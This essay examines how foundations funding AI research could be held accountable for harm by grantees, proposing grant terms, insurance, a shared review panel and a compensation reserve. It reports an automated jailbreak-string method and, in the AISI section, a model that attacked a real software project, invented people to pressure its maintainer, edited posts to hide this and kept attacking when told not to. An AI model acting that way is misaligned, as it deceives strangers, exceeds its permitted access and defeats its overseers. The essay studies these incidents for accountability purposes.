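Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts of interest. Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a good reason for someone outside both organisations to judge how the grant turned out.

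### Methods that outsiders can misuse

In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind published a way to generate strings of text that make chatbots answer dangerous requests. They found the strings through an automated search on freely available models, and some also worked on commercial chatbots. They warned the companies before publishing, then released their code. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

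Companies can use the code to test their defences, but criminals can also use it to get around them. Nobody seems to have traced a serious injury to it, so the harm is possible but unproven. A victim would also struggle to prove which method an attacker had used, because people share many similar methods online.

### A test that reached real people

The clearest example of harm to outsiders comes from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models before and after release. In July 2026, AISI asked several models to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It left their internet access on and had the developers' safeguards turned off to measure the models' full capabilities.

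AISI's *Incident Report* says that a model acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual internet traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down the tests within about an hour.

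In its 23 October account, AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm but was still serious. Nobody disputes that the model deceived strangers and tried to attack their software, though its developer and AISI are still studying why. AISI accepted part of the blame because it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without exceeding the intended limits.

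In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary Mythos 5 used to track its work, suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A funder should therefore not rely on a grantee's promise to tell a model not to cause harm, and technical limits on what the model can access are safer.

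Outside testers have also caused accidents involving Anthropic's models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One evaluation partner had built all four tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. If a foundation had paid for those tests, its grantee would have exposed outsiders to an attack while doing the safety work the foundation wanted.

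### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a $42,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2022 for a machine learning research group led by Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch's director. In April 2025 Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch, joined him.

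Some people concerned about AI risk were furious. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quotes the head of the campaign group PauseAI US calling Besiroglu "a traitor", and another critic who thought the news nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had fed into work on more powerful AI. Starting a new company does not prove that, and no one has shown that Mechanize has injured anyone. Its founders believe automation will make people much richer.

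Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) states that the organisation is neutral on whether faster AI progress is good. Sevilla acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI but says this is not their purpose. He points out that another co-founder left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. A funder that judged Epoch by what its former staff did next would have to count this departure along with any others.

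A grant agreement can specify who owns the work researchers produce with the grant, but it can do little about where they work next, and California law voids most contracts that restrict this. Epoch says it may sell departing staff the rights to commercialise work they did there, at a fair price. A funder worried about such sales could require that the grantee get its consent first, or that the grantee publish the work so that nobody has a private advantage.

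### Court liability

Someone injured by an AI grantee would face the same obstacles in court as the EcoHealth plaintiffs, since few foundations have actual control over the research they pay for. Even a board seat might not be enough, because one vote does not give a funder the power to direct staff. Under *Alvarez*, a court would also first ask whether Karnofsky was acting for Open Philanthropy or for OpenAI as a member of OpenAI's board.

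A plaintiff would also have to prove causation, which is especially hard when many groups publish similar methods. Courts can award full compensation to victims who win, and they can force defendants to hand over documents. But the control test discourages foundations from supervising grantees closely.

Grant agreements can shift liability further from the funder. At least one AI safety funder's template requires the grantee to cover claims against the funder and its donors that arise from the grantee's operations. Suppose the grantee has $1 million, victims have lost $3 million, and the foundation spends $400,000 on its legal defense. If the foundation collects first, the victims are left with $600,000. A foundation that wants to be accountable should limit such clauses or put victims' claims ahead of its own.

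### Required insurance

A foundation could require every grantee that does dangerous work to buy insurance, and add the premium to the grant. The foundation would then pay for some of the risk in advance, and a small nonprofit would have more money to compensate victims. An insurer might also refuse cover until the grantee restricted internet access or encrypted its data.

Ordinary liability insurance pays only if the insured party is legally liable, so a victim who could not win in court would get nothing. Drug trials offer a better model. In Germany, sponsors must carry insurance that compensates injured participants even if nobody is legally at fault. Insurance for AI research could work the same way, though the victims of an AI accident are usually strangers rather than volunteers with a known medical history. Someone would still have to decide whether the grantee's work had caused the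 loss.

Insurers have little data for setting premiums. They might charge a three-person research group as much as a large laboratory, or refuse to cover it, and the group might then drop useful work. Insurance is most useful for losses in the thousands or millions of dollars, such as the cost of restoring a hacked company's computers. It would not solve the judgment-proof problem for a disaster.

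### Grant terms

A foundation does not need a new law or anyone else's cooperation to write better grant agreements. An agreement for risky AI work could require the grantee to:

- report within 24 hours any theft of data, unauthorised access to a computer, or contact between a model under test and people outside the test;
- stop the affected work and keep its records until someone has reviewed them;
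- return unspent money if it broke an agreed safety rule, apart from what it needs to repair the damage.

A fixed deadline avoids arguments like the one over what "immediate" meant in EcoHealth's grant. The exception for repairs matters because if a foundation took back every dollar after an incident, the grantee might be unable to warn the people affected, and other grantees would learn to keep quiet about their own incidents.

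Grant terms that require a grantee to report incidents and stop work when told to can be enforced even if nobody can agree on who caused an injury, because the grantee breaches them by failing to report or stop. The terms do not compensate anyone by themselves, but an early warning lets people change passwords or patch their software. They bind only the grantee unless the foundation also accepts duties, such as answering every incident report within two days and recording what it decided. A court might, however, see the foundation's power to stop work as control over the grantee.

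Coefficient Giving publishes general guidance on its terms for grantee institutions, though individual agreements may be stricter. Its only typical compliance check on an American charity is to confirm that the charity is registered with the tax authorities, and program officers look into the project separately. Coefficient then follows most grants through phone calls. Grantees must return money left over from a restricted grant unless they get an extension, but the guidance does not mention a duty to report safety incidents. When the Silicon Valley Community Foundation pays a grant under expenditure responsibility, it requires formal reports, but Coefficient typically does not see them and advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible.

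Larger foundations in other fields already tie payments to grantees' conduct. Under the Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms & Conditions*, payments depend on whether the grantee has complied with the agreement, and the grantee needs the foundation's approval to change a budget category by more than 10%. An AI funder could add safety conditions to a similar payment clause without needing a new kind of contract.

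### Published reviews of grants that went wrong

Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant to OpenAI informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. It would assess whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities and whether OpenAI was a positive force for AI safety, but it did not promise to publish its findings.

A published review can examine the funder's decision to make a grant as well as the grantee's conduct. Without proving that the grant caused an injury, a reviewer can still find that the foundation ignored a warning or had no way of finding out whether its board seat was working. Coefficient already publishes the purpose of most grants and its reasons for making them, which a later reviewer can compare with the results.

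AISI's incident report is a useful example because it describes the institute's own mistakes. Epoch also publicly admitted a mistake. OpenAI had funded its mathematics test for AI, but Epoch told contributing mathematicians this only if they asked. Epoch promised to tell all contributors in future.

People tend to miss problems in their own work, even when they are trying to be honest. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It found a fourth only later, while collecting records for METR, an outside research group. A foundation reviewing its own grants has even less reason to search hard. It would be better if someone who did not recommend the grant wrote the review, and the grantee could check it for factual errors but not veto it.

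A careful foundation that publishes its failures could look worse than a secretive one, particularly if journalists compare only the number of incidents. Reviews also do little for victims unless they lead to compensation.

### A shared complaints and review panel

Someone harmed by a grantee may not know who funded the work, and a small foundation cannot run its own complaints office. Several funders could pay for a shared panel to hear complaints. If funders that together gave $1 billion a year contributed an amount equal to 0.2% of their grants, the panel would have $2 million a year for staff and outside experts. Every grant agreement would give the panel access to the grantee's and the funder's records.

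Coefficient Giving already has a channel for reports, though not a panel. People can report possible breaches of ethical or professional standards by its staff or grantees through EthicsPoint, an outside organisation that reviews reports before passing them on. They can report confidentially, and Coefficient says that staff with no involvement in the matter will see the report. However, Coefficient still decides what to do, and a stranger whose computer a grantee had hacked might not know the channel exists.

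The panel needs more than the power to investigate, because the IFC could reject its own complaints office's recommendation to pay survivors. Funders could agree in advance to follow the panel's decisions up to a fixed sum per incident. They should also appoint its members for fixed terms and let people outside philanthropy choose some of them. Otherwise, Coefficient, by far the largest funder, would have too much influence over who judged it.

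A panel can handle uncertain evidence better than a court because it does not have to rule for one side. It could find that a leak probably contributed to one attack and possibly to another, and criticise a foundation for poor judgment even if neither attack succeeded. It could also credit the foundation for supervising its grantee, rather than treat that supervision as evidence of control.

### A reserve for compensation

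A panel's decisions would help victims more if money to compensate them was already set aside. The same funders could pay an amount equal to 1% of their grants into a reserve, which would raise $10 million a year on $1 billion of annual grants. The United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines in a similar way since the 1980s, using a tax on each dose. Officials presume that a vaccine caused certain injuries if symptoms began within a set time after vaccination, so families do not first have to prove that it did.

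AI incidents are too varied for such a list, but the reserve could pay in proportion to the evidence. If the panel thought there was a 30% chance that a grantee's leak had caused a $1 million loss, the reserve would pay $300,000. Some victims would receive money for losses the grant did not cause, and others would receive less than the grant cost them. That seems fairer than awarding nothing whenever the chance is below 50%, as American courts usually do.

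A shared compensation pool can weaken deterrence, because all the contributing funders pay for harm caused by one foundation's reckless grants. The foundation that made the grant should therefore repay a fixed part of each compensation award, perhaps a quarter, whether or not it supervised the work. A cap on each award would protect other grantees' funding, and funders could set money aside every year instead of cancelling grants after an accident.

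### Excluding negligent grantees

A funder can refuse to give a negligent grantee more money, and several funders acting together could cut off almost all of its funding. This protects outsiders from a grantee that keeps making the same mistake. But it punishes the grantee without penalizing the funder that chose it, and does nothing for people who are already hurt.

Exclusion is also dangerous in a small field. If the largest AI safety funder dropped a research group and the others copied it, an untested accusation could end the group. People who feared that would hide their mistakes. Before funders jointly exclude a grantee, an independent panel should hear the grantee's side, set an end date for the exclusion and treat prompt reporting as a reason for leniency. Wellcome may be lenient with researchers who report their own breaches. Exclusion is best reserved for people who concealed an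 incident or repeatedly ignored a safety rule.

### Retroactive funding that counts harm

Some funders have tried paying for projects after they succeed. An investor pays for the research at the start and receives a certificate. If the research turns out well, a philanthropist buys the certificate. Manifund has run experiments of this kind. Supporters hope investors will look harder for good projects if they profit only when the research succeeds.

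In 2022 Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that markets in impact certificates could reward projects that do more harm than good on average. Suppose a $1 million project has a 50% chance of doing $3 million of good and a 50% chance of doing $10 million of harm. Its expected value to society is a loss of $3.5 million, before counting its cost. But a certificate cannot be worth less than zero, so it will sell for either $3 million or nothing. An investor who funds the project can expect $1.5 million back on average, a profit of $500,000.

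To account for harm, a market would have to make investors pay when their projects caused it. In this case, requiring a deposit of more than $1 million, forfeited if the project did harm, would remove the investor's expected profit. Deposits fail when harm is unlikely but would be huge, because investors would so rarely lose them that even a very large deposit would cost little on average.

Buyers could also refuse certificates for any project that looked harmful before it began, even if it turned out well. That would remove the reward for a lucky gamble, but it depends on an honest assessment made at the time. More simply, retroactive funders could do some good by paying for reports of failed experiments and near misses, which researchers otherwise have little reason to write.

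### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Reaches the funder? | Works if causation is disputed? | Helps victims? | Avoids penalising oversight? | Leaves useful research alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court liability | Rarely | No | Yes, if they win | No | Yes, while funders seldom lose |
| Required insurance | Through the premium | Partly | Up to the policy's limit | Yes | Small groups may not get cover |
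| Grant terms | Only if they bind it too | Yes | Through early warnings | Mostly | Yes |
| Published reviews | Yes | Yes | Little | Mostly | Yes |
| Shared panel | Yes | Yes | Yes, if funders follow its decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Compensation reserve | Yes | Yes, with reduced payments | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a cap |
| Exclusion | No | Poorly | No | No, it rewards concealment | Only if used sparingly |
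| Retroactive funding | Early investors only | Poorly | Only if deposits go to them | Yes | Yes, but it favours risky bets |

Grant terms, a shared panel and a reserve are the strongest mechanisms because they make up for one another's weaknesses. The reserve pays the claims that the panel upholds, and the panel judges those claims using records that the grant terms require grantees to keep. Without good grant terms, the panel would depend on whatever records the grantee chose to keep.

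As of late 2026, AI funders use only parts of these mechanisms. Coefficient publishes its reasons for most grants, takes back unspent restricted money and has an outside channel for complaints. Manifund has tried retroactive funding. Coefficient's guidance for grantees does not describe a fund for third parties harmed by grantees or a panel that could overrule its decisions. Grant agreements are mostly private, so other funders may have stricter, unpublished rules.

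### A leaked dataset

Suppose a foundation gives an institute $2 million to measure whether AI models can write attack software. The institute collects thousands of working attacks into a dataset and stores it insecurely, and a stranger copies it. Two months later, criminals shut down the computers of 12 clinics, which lose a total of $6 million. The institute says the criminals could have written the software themselves with a public AI model.

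Under the grant terms, the institute has to report the theft within a day of noticing it and stop adding to the dataset. The foundation withholds the next payment, except for the cost of investigating the theft and warning software companies. Those companies fix some of the weaknesses before anyone exploits them. If the institute had kept quiet to protect its reputation, it would have broken the agreement even if the dataset had played no part in the attacks.

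The clinics then complain to the panel, which compares the criminals' software with the dataset. At five clinics, which lost $2.5 million, long passages of the software's code are identical to code in the dataset, and the panel puts the chance that the leak contributed at 80%. At the other seven, which lost $3.5 million, the resemblance is only general, and the panel puts the chance at 20%. The panel also learns from the foundation's file that a reviewer had asked for $60,000 of extra security, which the program officer cut from the budget. It publishes its findings but leaves out details that would help another attacker.

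The reserve pays the first group $2 million and the second $700,000. The foundation must repay a quarter of the total, $675,000, which is more than eleven times what the extra security would have cost. The clinics still bear $3.3 million of their losses, but they avoid years of litigation they would probably lose. They could keep the right to sue the institute for the rest.

This arrangement has gaps. A clinic that never learned of the leak would not know to complain, so the panel should contact likely victims itself. Paying victims also would not get the dataset back. If criminals kept using it for ten years, the panel would have to reopen the case or leave later victims with nothing, and a reserve of $10 million a year could run out.

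### Disasters that leave nobody to sue

If a grantee's work led to a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, the foundation and most of the people who could make a claim, no insurance policy, panel or reserve would work. The threat of paying would not have made the foundation more careful either, because it would have known that nobody could collect. Accountability for these dangers has to begin with smaller harms and near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not.

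The attack on the software project in AISI's test was a near miss, and AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. Near misses are much more common than disasters. If funders make 1,000 risky grants a year, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of a near miss and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, they can expect 20 near misses a year and one disaster every ten years. A panel that examined every near miss would have about 200 to learn from for every disaster.

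A grant agreement should name the events that trigger a review, so that a grantee cannot avoid one by calling an event harmless. These could include the theft of a dataset, a model contacting strangers during a test, or managers overruling a staff member's safety warning. The review should also examine the funder's decisions. Weil's proposal to add punitive damages in cases of smaller harm has the same aim, but it depends on a successful lawsuit, while a review panel could act even when nobody was hurt.

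Some grantees will overlook or hide near misses, so the panel should also inspect a random sample of grants with no reported problems. Checking 5% of the 1,000 grants would mean 50 inspections a year. A group that failed to report a near miss should face a harsher response than one that reported several.

Near misses are useful warnings only if they have the same causes as the disaster. Better password security would prevent many leaks, but it would not stop a laboratory from deliberately training a model it could not control. Some dangerous projects may give no warning at all. Hits-based funders accept that many grants will fail, but they could not learn from a failure that killed everyone. For such a project, the only useful check happens before the funder pays the grant, and it should include someone who can stop the grant and gains nothing if the research succeeds.
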